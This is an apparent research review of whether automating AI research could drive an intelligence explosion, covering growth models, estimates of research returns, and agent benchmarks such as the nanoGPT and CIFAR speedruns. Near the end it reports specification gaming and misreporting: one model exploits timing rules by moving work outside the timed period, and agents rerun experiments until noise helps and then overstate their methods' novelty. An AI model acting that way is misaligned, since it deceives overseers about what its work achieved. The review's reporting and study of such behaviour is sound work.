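In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) questions whether the long acceleration happened. Growth clearly rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but Garfinkel finds almost no evidence that this continued an older trend. A single transition from slow to fast growth fits the data at least as well as a long acceleration does.

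Much of the problem is the data. Garfinkel traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to one speculative paragraph in an older book. The trend is also sensitive to errors in the population estimates. In Kremer's data, population grew by 0.037% a year in the 10,000 years before AD 1 and by 0.061% a year from then until 1500. If there were 255 million people in AD 1 instead of 170 million, the rates would be 0.042% and 0.034%, which means growth slowed.

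Garfinkel also thinks Kremer's model overstates how much innovation contributed to growth before modern times. For example, farmers can feed more people by taking known crops to new land, and Kremer concedes that new settlement may have raised early population growth. This objection matters most for AI because the reply depends on evidence that larger populations produced more ideas and that those ideas enlarged the population further. A record of accelerating growth is not enough to establish this.

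In a comment on Garfinkel's essay, Christiano accepts that the data for AD 1 to 1500 are too poor to use, but argues that the reliable data, from after 1500, show growth speeding up. He also argues that a model with a series of separate growth periods should fit better than a smooth curve even if it is wrong, because it has more adjustable numbers. Roodman adds, in his reply to Garfinkel, that the economy can accelerate without the growth rate being proportional to output, as long as the rate rises with output.

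Roodman's own results partly support Garfinkel. When the model is fitted only to earlier data, actual world output in 1820 falls at the 95th percentile of its predictions, and the model also underestimates output in 1870 and 1913. Growth since 1990 has been slower than it predicts. Roodman accepts that growth may have accelerated in separate episodes, which may all be in the past. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* calls the fit with steady acceleration reasonable but ambiguous. That seems fair for the last few centuries but too favorable to steady acceleration for earlier periods.

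### Computer chips

The record for chips is far better. Engineers use computers to lay out, simulate and check new chips, so each generation of chips speeds up work on the next. Returns to research were also high, with an r of about 5 on Bloom and colleagues' figures. But research effort rose far more slowly than chip density, which kept growing at a steady rate. If effort had been proportional to density, each doubling of density would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast, and five doublings would have made it 16 times as fast.

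The likely explanation is that chips were used for only a small share of the research. Faster computers shortened the simulations, but people still had to decide what to build, develop materials and equipment, and find out why a production line was failing. As computing got cheaper, tasks that computers could not do made up more of the remaining work.

Chan and colleagues point out that better hardware usually depends on years of manufacturing and construction, whereas a company can use better AI software in its research almost immediately. Ord credits Ray Solomonoff in 1985, and later Hans Moravec, with early mathematical models of feedback through chips, in which AI labour speeds up chip progress and produces explosive growth.

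### How much feedback is enough

A simple example shows how partial feedback can fall short. Suppose that a share s of research input scales with the technology and that everything else, including human labour, makes up the rest, H. In the Cobb-Douglas form, a standard way for economists to combine inputs, research effort is

E = H^(1−s) × A^s

A 1% increase in the machines' contribution then raises research effort by s%. If H is fixed, the growth equation makes the growth rate of A proportional to A^(sλ − β). Growth accelerates only if sλ is greater than β, which is the same as

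s × r > 1

With r = 1.4, which is within the range of central estimates for AI software, s must exceed 1/1.4 (about 0.71). The table shows yearly growth for this r, with λ = 1 and a starting rate of 10%.

| Share that scales with the technology (s) | After one doubling of A | After three doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.1% | 2.3% |
| 0.25 | 7.2% | 3.8% |
| 0.5 | 8.6% | 6.4% |
| 0.71 | 10% | 10% |
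| 0.9 | 11.4% | 14.7% |
| 1 | 12.2% | 18.1% |

Feedback below the threshold still raises the growth rate. If human input grows by 4% a year, the technology in this example settles at 5.6% growth without feedback and at 9.3% with s = 0.5. A technology can therefore help to improve itself, and progress faster, without ever accelerating, as may have happened with chips.

With r = 5, chip progress would have accelerated if chips' share of research input, s, had reached 0.2. It didn't accelerate, so on these figures s was below 0.2. But the estimate of r also depends on s, because Bloom and colleagues measure research by its cost, which misses most of the gain from cheaper computing. Suppose half of research input grew as fast as chip density, at 35% a year, and the other half grew at the measured 6.8%. Effective research effort would then have grown by about 21% a year. Since density still grew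 at a constant rate, r would be about 1.7, and r times s would be about 0.84, again below 1. We can infer from steady progress that the feedback was too weak for acceleration, but not whether chips did little of the research or ideas got harder to find faster than the cost figures suggest.

The same condition applies to population, but s can exceed 1 because it is no longer a share of a fixed set of inputs. In Kremer's model, 1% better technology fed 3% more people, so s was about 3 and growth would accelerate at any r above a third. When richer families began to have fewer children, s fell to zero or below. Garfinkel found that Kremer's model may not predict acceleration at all if one of its main parameters is estimated from more recent data. Bloom and colleagues' figures for the modern US economy imply an r between 0.3 and 0.4, which is close to the threshold of a third.

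The example assumes that r, s, the number of people and experimental compute stay constant, that feedback has no delay, and that the machines' contribution is proportional to A. The Cobb-Douglas form also sets the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace another, at 1. If people and machines are harder to substitute for each other than this form assumes, the effective s falls as machine work becomes plentiful, and the feedback weakens. If AI systems learn to do tasks that people used to do, s rises. Progress could then slow at s = 0.5 and accelerate once s passed 0.71, even if the returns to research never changed.

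Chan and colleagues report that at Anthropic, AI systems were writing more than 80% of code by May 2026 and completed 26% of research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August. Neither figure measures s, which is how much research effort would rise if the AI contribution grew by 1%. If people still have to choose the experiments and judge the results, s could be well below either figure.

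Cunningham and colleagues instead estimate the strength of the whole loop, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which measures what AI models can do. Acceleration sustains itself only if each one-point gain on the index raises the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Based on the speed-ups that AI engineers report, they roughly estimate that each point has raised productivity by about 9% since coding agents appeared, and they find that this figure has been rising.

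## Whether more automated researchers can offset harder ideas

If AI systems did all the research and nothing else ran short, progress would accelerate even as ideas got harder to find, as long as r, the returns to research effort, was above 1. Most central estimates of r for AI software are slightly above 1, but their ranges are wide enough to allow either a rapid acceleration or a gradual slowdown.

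### Estimates of r for AI software

When a technology and the research effort behind it have both grown steadily, r is the technology's growth rate divided by the effort's. In their 2025 report for Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give a simple estimate of r for computer algorithms of all kinds. The median algorithm became about 28% more efficient each year on large problems, while US programming jobs and computer-science degrees grew by about 7% a year. This gives an r of 4, though they call the assumptions behind this figure questionable.

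Most other estimates come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Its researchers fitted the growth equation to data on how efficient programs had become, usually measuring effort by the number of researchers publishing in a field. In 2025 Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill did the same for three subfields of AI and got central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. The table combines some of their results with earlier ones.

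| Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 |
| Linear programming, a standard optimisation problem | 1.1 | not given |
| Image recognition, Ho and Whitfill | 1.3 | 0.7–2.1 |
| Image recognition, earlier estimate | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Language models, Ho and Whitfill | 1.9 | 1.1–3.2 |
| Programs that solve logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 | not given |

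The third subfield Ho and Whitfill studied was reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. Chan and colleagues report its 90% interval as 0.4 to 2.7. Of the three subfields, only language models have an interval entirely above 1.

The r for AI software therefore seems to lie between the values that Bloom and colleagues' figures imply for the whole US economy (about 0.3) and for computer chips (about 5). Part of the gap between AI and chips arises because Bloom and colleagues counted spending on equipment as research effort, while the AI estimates include only people. Doubling people and equipment together achieves more than doubling people alone, so including only people gives a lower r.

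Eth and Davidson adjusted the figures by judgement. Most of the estimates measure how much more efficient training has become, so they leave out improvements developers make after training, such as better tools, and changes that let a system do something new. Eth and Davidson thought that including either could double r, and their best guess was 1 to 4. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2, because an explosion driven by software alone would have to happen on a fixed stock of chips, whereas past researchers had more chips every year.

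### How fast AI software has improved

Published rates of software progress differ enormously, so estimates of r do too. Cunningham and colleagues collect several of these rates, as does Karthik Tadepalli in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. The last column of the table shows the r that each rate would imply if research effort had grown 2.4-fold a year, about as fast as staff at leading AI companies has grown since late 2022. The calculation uses logarithmic growth rates, so if efficiency also grew 2.4-fold a year, r would be exactly 1.

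| What the estimate covers | Efficiency gain per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Training improvements that work equally well at any scale, 2012–23 | 1.1-fold | 0.1 |
| Training small models | 1.5-fold | 0.5 |
| Training the largest models | 2.5-fold | 1.1 |
| Training language models, 2012–23 | 2.7-fold | 1.2 |
| Running open models at a fixed score on science questions | 3.2-fold | 1.4 |
| All stages of development, 2025 estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.5 |
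| All stages of development, 2026 estimate | 10-fold | 2.7 |

Some of these rates cover the decade before the staff figures begin, so the implied values are rough. The table gives 1.2 for training language models, while Ho and Whitfill got 1.9, probably because company staff has grown faster than the number of published authors.

The cost of running a model determines how many automated researchers a company can afford, but existing estimates of r for AI research use the cost of training. Running costs may be falling faster than training costs. Chan and colleagues cite a finding that the price of reaching a given level of performance fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. Cheaper chips account for some of that drop. Nobody has estimated r from running costs over a long period.

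### From an r above 1 to a tenfold speed-up

Chan and colleagues calculated how soon progress would speed up under full automation. They used λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages over Ho and Whitfill's three subfields. With these values, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(1.40 − 1.01) ≈ 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long.

At that rate, software has to double about 8.5 times before progress is ten times as fast. Chan and colleagues assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, based on a recent estimate of how quickly training is getting cheaper. The next ones take 3.4 months, 2.6 months, 2 months and so on. Nine doublings, the next whole number, take

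4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

How long the same nine doublings take depends heavily on the length of the first. If the first takes 8.4 months, Epoch AI's estimate of the doubling time for language models up to 2023, all nine would take 32 months. Eth and Davidson expect millions of automated researchers to shorten the first doubling, perhaps to a month or two, in which case all nine would take four to eight months.

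The answer also depends on λ and β separately. A λ of 1.40 is unusually high; Ord and Tadepalli both assume that λ is at most 1. A value above 1 means that researchers working in parallel help one another more than they duplicate one another's work. The table lowers both exponents while keeping r at about 1.4, and each row starts with a doubling time of 4.5 months.

| λ | β | Improvement in software before progress is ten times as fast | Time needed |
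|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 370-fold | 17 months |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 3,900-fold | 23 months |
| 0.70 | 0.51 | 130,000-fold | 32 months |

The time only doubles between the top and bottom rows, but the required improvement grows several hundredfold. If software on today's chips could improve only 10,000-fold, the tenfold speed-up would happen in the first two rows but not the last, even though r is the same in all three. An r above 1 is enough for some acceleration, but a large one also requires enough room for software to improve.

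The 17-month result is also close to the point where the model breaks down. If every doubling took 76% as long as the last, infinitely many would fit into about 19 months. Something would have to slow progress before then, possibly before the tenfold speed-up.

Progress could be fast at first even if r is below 1. Eth and Davidson give an example in which automation shortens the first doubling to a month and r is 0.7. Each doubling then takes 35% longer than the one before, so the first five take about ten months and improve software roughly 30-fold. They think this may be similar to how much the most advanced AI now improves in a year from better software, better chips and higher spending combined. An outside observer might not notice the slowdown for most of a year.

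### Why the true r could be lower or higher

The computing power used to train notable AI models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and many software gains may have depended on that growth. Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested this in 2025 by retraining older model designs with and without particular innovations, then extrapolating the differences to the largest models. Tadepalli reports that they accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes that help more at larger scales contributed a factor of 2,700, which leaves a factor of about 2.6, or 9% a year, for everything else.

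Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example of the problem, in which better algorithms raise capabilities only if the company has enough training compute to exploit them. If compute stopped growing, capabilities would level off however good the algorithms became. An estimate of r from past data would not reveal this limit, because compute grew throughout the period.

They also suggest that researchers may have developed algorithms for very large training runs because they expected larger runs every year. If the stock of chips were fixed, AI systems could look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. The 9% would then reflect what researchers were aiming for, and progress on fixed hardware could be much faster. Gundlach and colleagues' results fit either explanation.

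Counting published authors is also an unreliable way to measure research effort. A narrow count of language-model authors leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose ideas proved useful, while a broad count includes many who contributed nothing. These errors don't affect the estimate if effective research effort grew at the same rate as the count. But if it grew 40% faster, an estimate of 1.4 would fall to 1.

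AI systems now contribute research effort that counts of authors leave out. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Dividing recent progress by staff growth alone will therefore overestimate r.

Correcting other omissions would raise the estimate. Chan and colleagues assume that a more capable system adds to research effort in proportion to the gain in A. But even a very large number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one brilliant one, so a more capable system could add much more.

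The growth equation may also not apply at such speeds, since economists have checked it only against growth of a few per cent a year. It implies that unlimited researchers could make unlimited progress immediately, but researchers have to solve some problems in sequence, and chip speed is limited.

### How far software could improve before r falls

Even if r is above 1 when AI systems take over the research, it can't stay there. Software can get only so much out of a fixed stock of chips, and at that limit r is zero because further research achieves nothing. Eth and Davidson see no reason for this limit to be just above the first systems able to do all AI research. They expect training such systems to take orders of magnitude more computation than a human brain performs by adulthood, which suggests plenty of room for improvement.

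In Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that a software-driven intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. A year of progress here includes the usual contribution from additional compute, which software improvements would have to replace.

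If training compute grows four- to fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, together they grow roughly 12- to 15-fold a year. Software would have to improve about 2,000- to 3,000-fold to match three years of this growth, and at least 60 billion-fold to match ten. Giving the ten-year gain a 20% chance is therefore a bold estimate of how inefficient today's software is.

On the same arithmetic, a million-fold improvement is a little over five years of progress. Davidson and Houlden quote Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that such an improvement might take a company from 30,000 AI researchers, at the level of top experts and each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, to 30 million that are far more able and think 120 times as fast as a person.

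They call their model a "back-of-the-envelope calculation". They estimate how far software is from its limits using interviews about how much more efficient than the brain AI could become. In a later reply to readers, one of them accepted that this distance is much more uncertain than their simulations assume, which would make very large explosions more likely than they had estimated. A wider range should also make it more likely that software reaches its limits soon, although the reply was about the larger explosions.

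### Efficiency and capability

The estimates above treat research effort as a single quantity, which implies that enough weak researchers can always do the work of a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible, doubting, for example, that any number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT language models.

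In Tadepalli's model, AI research consists of many tasks. Capability is the share of them that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research a unit of compute produces on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit total research output, and if only capability improves, a company spreads the same automated labour over more tasks. Progress accelerates in the long run only if the returns to research are above 1 for both capability and efficiency.

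How much the human bottleneck limits research depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which Tadepalli sets at 0.61. At that value, however cheap AI became, total research could rise at most about sixfold if AI could do half of the tasks, and about 35-fold if it could do three quarters. If tasks could not substitute for one another at all, these limits would be twofold and fourfold.

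Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates how fast capability grows from the time horizons published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes about half the time. Horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023. From the range of task lengths in METR's tests, Tadepalli infers that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. He attributes 46% of the growth in horizons to software and the rest to compute. The resulting return for capability is 3.45, with a 95% range from 0.6 to 8.2.

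Tadepalli estimates that the return for efficiency is only 1.07, with a range from 0.45 to 2.5. He pools four of the published rates of software progress, including Gundlach and colleagues' 9% a year, and divides the result by the growth of research staff.

He then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from these ranges. The return for capability was above 1 in 85% of them, and the return for efficiency was above 1 in 56%. In 49%, both were above 1 and an intelligence explosion occurred. Tadepalli says the 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the ranges to cover the published evidence. Ruling out the lowest estimates of efficiency growth, for example, would raise the share without any change in the world.

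His firmer result is that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, since it had the lower return in 80% of the simulations. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

The capability estimate assumes that METR's tasks are like the work AI companies still give to people. METR needs tasks it can time and score, but choosing a research direction is hard to score. If people mostly keep work of that kind, AI systems with longer time horizons could automate less of the remaining work than Tadepalli infers. His model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments and counts better-than-human research judgement only as a gain in efficiency.

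### The length of each cycle

In the growth equation, better software speeds up research immediately, but in practice a company has to finish an improvement before using it in the next round of research. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. It might be seconds for a system that rewrites the program controlling it, months for a new way of training models, and decades for a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking technology.

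If every round takes three months, a company completes only four a year. Each round could achieve more than the last, and growth could be faster than exponential, but the total of four finite improvements is still finite. The equation predicts infinite progress when r is above 1, but that requires the rounds to keep getting shorter quickly enough.

A minimum generation time could matter well before that point. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, software doubles about every two weeks when progress is ten times as fast. If each generation still took three months, it would have to improve software about a hundredfold to keep up that pace.

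Ord thinks it very unlikely that rounds can become arbitrarily short. He considers it plausible that they would shorten as machines took over from people, which would speed up progress, and then reach a minimum length. If each round then improved AI by the same percentage, AI would keep improving exponentially at a very fast but steady rate until it approached a ceiling. The acceleration that the estimates of r describe would be only one phase of this progress.

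This makes an explosion harder to recognise from growth rates. If a measure of AI rose by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, growth would be faster than exponential but need not be heading for infinity. The choice of measure also matters, since a time horizon could become infinite just because a system stopped making mistakes on one kind of task, even if it still couldn't do others.

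### Whether the feedback is strong enough today

Cunningham and colleagues put the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration at a gain of about 15% in research productivity for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. This threshold rests on two estimates. First, developers need to make training about 15% more efficient to gain a point without more hardware. Second, efficiency and research inputs have both grown roughly threefold a year, so the paper sets r at 1, meaning a 15% gain in efficiency takes about 15% more research effort. Each point therefore has to add the equivalent of about 15% more research effort for progress to keep its pace.

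The threshold depends on r. At Ho and Whitfill's estimate of 1.9 for language models, it would be about 8%, slightly below the 9% that Cunningham and colleagues estimate for recent models. Ho and Whitfill's r counts compute as well as people, so it is not interchangeable with an r that counts only people. But the conclusion that the feedback is still too weak depends on r being near 1.

The 9% figure comes from a rough comparison of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when AI had not been clearly shown to help engineers. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers said AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. At 15% a point, they would have been more than nine times as productive.

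Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers in METR's own survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain over 16 points would be only about 4% per point. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company's survey of how staff use its models for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR added that its earlier research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get.

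The survey also measured people's productivity, and people are only one input to research. If labour made up a third of research inputs, roughly its share in an estimate of what companies spend on developing models, a fourfold gain in staff productivity would multiply total research effort by only about 1.6, or 3% a point.

But an average can hide a rising trend. If each of the first eight points had raised productivity by 4% and each of the last eight by 14%, productivity would still have risen about fourfold in total, but the latest points would be close to the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has probably been growing, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

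### Evidence from inside AI companies

Automation has spread quickly at Anthropic. AI's share of approved code rose from the low single digits in January 2025 to more than 80% by May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI systems completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August 2026. The systems are also getting better at research judgement. When Anthropic compared Claude's research decisions with those of its human researchers, the 2025 models did better half the time and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time.

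Figures on code output are hard to convert into a speed-up of research. Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has tried to work out what this implies for research productivity. If engineers used to spend half their time on work other than coding, and AI did not speed up that half, they could finish at most twice as many projects, with twice as much code, even if coding took no time. An eightfold increase must then mean that the other work has sped up too, or that engineers now write much more code per project, some of it perhaps of little value. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

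Outside evaluators have also begun to assess the companies' research, as METR did in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Directly measuring how fast a company's models improve would provide stronger evidence than surveying its staff about how productive they feel.

The result of such a measurement would depend on which tasks were chosen, though. Cunningham and colleagues warn that AI progress could speed up on easily checked work, such as optimising code, without speeding up as much in broader abilities. This could still strengthen the feedback, since AI research includes many easily checked tasks, but it may be weak evidence of progress on other tasks.

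Even a doubled pace of progress would not show that acceleration had become self-sustaining. A one-off doubling of research effort would have the same effect if λ were 1, and progress would then slow again as ideas got harder to find. Whether acceleration is self-sustaining depends on how much the models have to improve to produce the speed-up. If research productivity had doubled while the models gained five points on the Epoch index, each point would have added about 15%, which is enough to meet the threshold, compared with about 4% per point if the doubling had taken 16 points.

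Chan and colleagues describe AI companies' reporting on the automation of their research as incomplete and uneven. Outside researchers therefore can't fully check how much of any speed-up comes from AI rather than from additional chips and staff. Cunningham and colleagues list the data that would help most: how quickly algorithmic efficiency is improving inside the companies, what share of technical advances comes from AI, and how research spending is divided between people, experiments and running AI systems. They found no public data on what any company spends on running AI for research. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell whether a speed-up came from better models or from running far more copies of them.

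## Which improvements AI agents can find, and how soon they run out

Running more copies of a model adds little if every copy finds the same improvements. The growth equation leaves this out because it treats progress as a single level, A, and doesn't track who found which improvement. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) does track this. In its model, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by writing and running code) search quickly but can reach only some of the possible improvements. They are like a short robot in an orchard, which picks the lower branches faster than a person could but can't reach the upper ones.

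### The apple-picking model

Let q be the share of possible improvements within the agents' reach. Suppose people find improvements at a rate of 1 per unit of spending, and agents find the reachable ones at a rate of 5. If a company spends x on agents and y on people, the share that remains unfound is

unfound share = q × e^(−5x − y) + (1 − q) × e^(−y)

With q = 0.6, the company should start by spending only on agents. Their advantage over people shrinks as the improvements they can find run out, and it disappears after about 0.36 units of spending. By then, agents can still find 10% of all improvements, and they do so at a rate of 5 × 10% = 50% per unit. People search more slowly but can find everything that is left, which is half of all improvements, so their rate is also 1 × 50% = 50% per unit. If the company had spent the same amount on people instead, 70% of the improvements would still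 be unfound.

If the company spent another 0.36 units on the same agents, the unfound share would fall only from 50% to 42%, while spending the same amount on people would bring it down to 35%. Spending on agents alone could never bring the share below 40%.

Now suppose the next generation of models raises the reach to 0.8. Agents can then easily find improvements that only people could find before, so running them becomes worthwhile again.

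| | Unfound, within reach | Unfound, out of reach | Total unfound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any search, reach 0.6 | 60% | 40% | 100% |
| After 0.36 units on agents | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| New model, reach 0.8 | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| After another 0.36 units on agents | 5% | 20% | 25% |

Each generation therefore brings a jump followed by a slowdown. People would have needed about 0.69 units of spending to match the first jump, so the agents roughly halved the cost. But when people take over again, they find the same percentage of the remaining improvements per unit of spending as before. The agents have moved research ahead by a fixed amount of work without making it permanently faster.

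The model also implies that agents can improve software a lot if only people have optimized it, but little if similar agents have already worked on it. Cunningham and Shetty loosely estimate that agents in March 2026 could do the equivalent of a week to a month of expert work on an optimization problem. Running the same agent again would not add the same amount.

They describe the model as simple. It leaves out the possibility that a human discovery creates new improvements for agents to find, or that people use AI to search faster. Karthik Tadepalli points out in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that the model also treats AI labour as abundant, so it can't show what happens when a company lacks the compute to run enough agents.

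### When successive jumps grow

The jumps can get larger if agents improve the next generation of agents. Cunningham and Shetty model this by making each generation's reach depend on how many improvements people and agents have found so far. Without further human input, the jumps grow only if a small increase in one generation's reach exposes enough new improvements to increase the next generation's reach by a larger amount.

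Suppose reach has risen by 10 points on some scale of difficulty. If the product is 0.8, the next increases are 8, 6.4 and 5.1 points, and all the increases, including the first, add up to no more than 50 points, however many there are. If the product is 1.2, the next increases are 12, 14.4 and 17.3 points.

This condition plays the same role as r > 1 in the growth equation, but the product can change as agents move up the tree. Improvements may be plentiful at one level of difficulty and scarce at the next, so a series of growing jumps could end abruptly. The product could also differ between parts of AI research. Cunningham and Shetty think agents will find relatively little in pre-training, the long first stage of training a language model, because it is expensive to check whether a change works at full scale. They expect agents to find more in prompts and the software around a model,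 where agents can test ideas cheaply.

### Autoresearch, AlphaEvolve and the nanoGPT speedrun

In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy set an agent to work on the training program of a small language model, in a project called autoresearch. Each trial took about five minutes on one chip. Over about two days the agent tried roughly 700 changes and kept about 20. Together these cut the time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, by about 11%, an average of around half a percent each. Karpathy had not found these changes himself but did not consider them novel. Most adjusted existing settings, and some only changed the random seed, which is closer to luck than to improvement.

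Google's AlphaEvolve, an agent that improves programs by repeatedly varying and selecting them, had already found valuable changes in 2025. It made an important routine in the training of Google's Gemini models 23% faster and found a better scheduling rule that recovered 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing power. Speeding up one routine speeds up training by much less than it speeds up the routine. If this routine took 5% of the training time, for instance, training would finish about 1% sooner.

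The nanoGPT speedrun allows a comparison between AI agents and people. It is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and March 2026, contestants set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. One of the best human ideas was Muon, a new optimizer (the part of a training program that adjusts the model's weights), which cut the time by 21% in October 2024. Developers of much larger models have since adopted it. By spring 2026, AI agents had received partial credit for four records, two of which cut the time by about 1.2% and 0.9%.

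Comparing them with Muon is a little unfair to the agents, because Muon was the third record, when large savings were easier to find. From record 19 to record 82, set in April 2026, no record saved more than 8%, and the average was about 1.3%. Manish Shetty of METR (2026) classified the first 77 records by how non-obvious each idea was. Shetty rated all four AI-credited records shallow or moderate, but notes that a random sample of recent human records would not look very different. Each of the four also had a human co-contributor, and nobody has disclosed how many failed attempts preceded them.

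Shallow ideas can add up to a large speedup. By Shetty's classification, shallow and moderate ideas made training about 21 times as fast, and deeper ideas contributed a further factor of about 1.5. Similarly, ideas that contestants imported directly from elsewhere sped up training by a factor of 6.7, compared with 1.6 for ideas they invented.

But the supply of ideas to import is limited. METR (2026) estimated in July that a 1% speed-up cost about $200 of people's time during roughly the first 18 records, when contestants were mostly catching up with published research. After that, each 1% cost about $2,500, or 16 hours of work. An agent that can only import and adapt ideas might make fast progress for a while, then have to wait for someone to invent more.

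The working time needed for each 1% gain stayed level after that rise, even though training became about twice as fast. In the growth equation, this would mean a β near zero, so ideas would not be getting harder to find. METR doubts that this pattern would hold over a wider range. Its estimates of working time come from interviews with two contributors and a language model's guesses, and they leave out the work behind any published research that contestants used.

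### Newer agents and later records

METR also ran agents on the speedrun, starting from record 78 and spending up to $10,000 on each run. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise when METR repeated the measurements. Claude Opus 4.8 achieved a real gain of about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%. The contest's maintainer described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and would have accepted changes worth only 50–60% of those gains.

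Assuming human work costs $2,500 per 1% gain, Opus 4.8 was better value than people up to a budget of about $3,300. METR calls this break-even point the expenditure horizon. It falls to $120 if people can find a 1% gain for $1,000. The starting code already contained at least one improvement by an AI agent, which would have lowered the scores if the apple-picking model is right.

In a second version of the contest, participants compete to use the fewest training steps and may change only the optimizer and related settings. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that Opus 4.7 reached 2,930 steps in May, beating the human baseline of 2,990. Two agents had made about 10,000 training runs between them. The best result humans later claimed was 2,600 steps. The apple-picking model predicts such a human lead once agents have taken the easy gains, although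 these people may have had AI help.

The 2,600 figure comes from Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, which describes a larger test of 18 models. The models started from 3,290 steps and had no internet access. Claude Fable 5 closed 82% of the gap to the human record, Opus 5 54%, Opus 4.8 39% and GPT-5.5 8%. None of them found a fundamentally new method.

Nearly all the models had the same good ideas, and their results differed mainly because some tested those ideas more carefully. Weaker models dropped an idea after one bad result, even when their own bug had caused it. Stronger models repeated borderline tests and went back to rejected ideas after changing other parts of the program. So the improvements an agent can find depend on how well it runs experiments as well as on its ideas.

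Fulcrum's *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes an especially clear jump between models. The task was to train an image-recognition network to 94% accuracy as fast as possible on one chip. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not improve on the record of 1.98 seconds. Fable 5 cut it by 7.6%, to 1.83 seconds, mainly by training on smaller images at first. Researchers had long used this trick in another image-recognition contest, but not in this one. Opus 4.8 had listed the idea in one run but left it untested, on the mistaken assumption that a known solution already used it.

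Agents may reach their own limit and stop making progress long before the field does. The results for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 alone might have led someone to conclude that the task had no easy improvements left. Fable 5's result also needed careful checking, because most of its program's apparent 22% speedup came from exploiting the timing rules, for example by moving work outside the timed period.

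### Tests of new ideas and research judgement

Speedruns reward small improvements to an existing program. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) report a test by Epoch AI in which agents instead had to invent a training method that beat a strong older one. The benchmark was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a technique researchers had recently published for letting a model learn from its own mistakes. The agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, had not seen the paper describing it, and each received 3,000 hours of chip time.

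GPT-5.6 Sol's method recovered 15% of the human method's gain, and Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's method appeared to copy existing techniques. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score, and their write-ups overstated how novel and useful their methods were.

A shortage of ideas can't be the whole explanation. The later models GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had probably seen the paper during training but still didn't fully match its results, so agents also had trouble making a known method work. The comparison is also demanding because Owen and Bye chose a method that had succeeded. Many human teams with the same budget would presumably have found nothing as good.

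*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published in *AI as Normal Technology*, summarises a July 2026 study in which Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. They completed all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors graded the work and rejected both results. Two papers are a very small sample, and authors may prefer their own approach.

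Agents did much better on *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which measures how well a model chooses experiments and interprets the results. It has eight research tasks, such as selecting training data for a language model. The model being tested only describes experiments, and a separate coding agent carries them out, so programming skill should matter little. Each attempt can use 40 hours on one H100 chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work under the same limits and compared agents with the best human attempt at each task.

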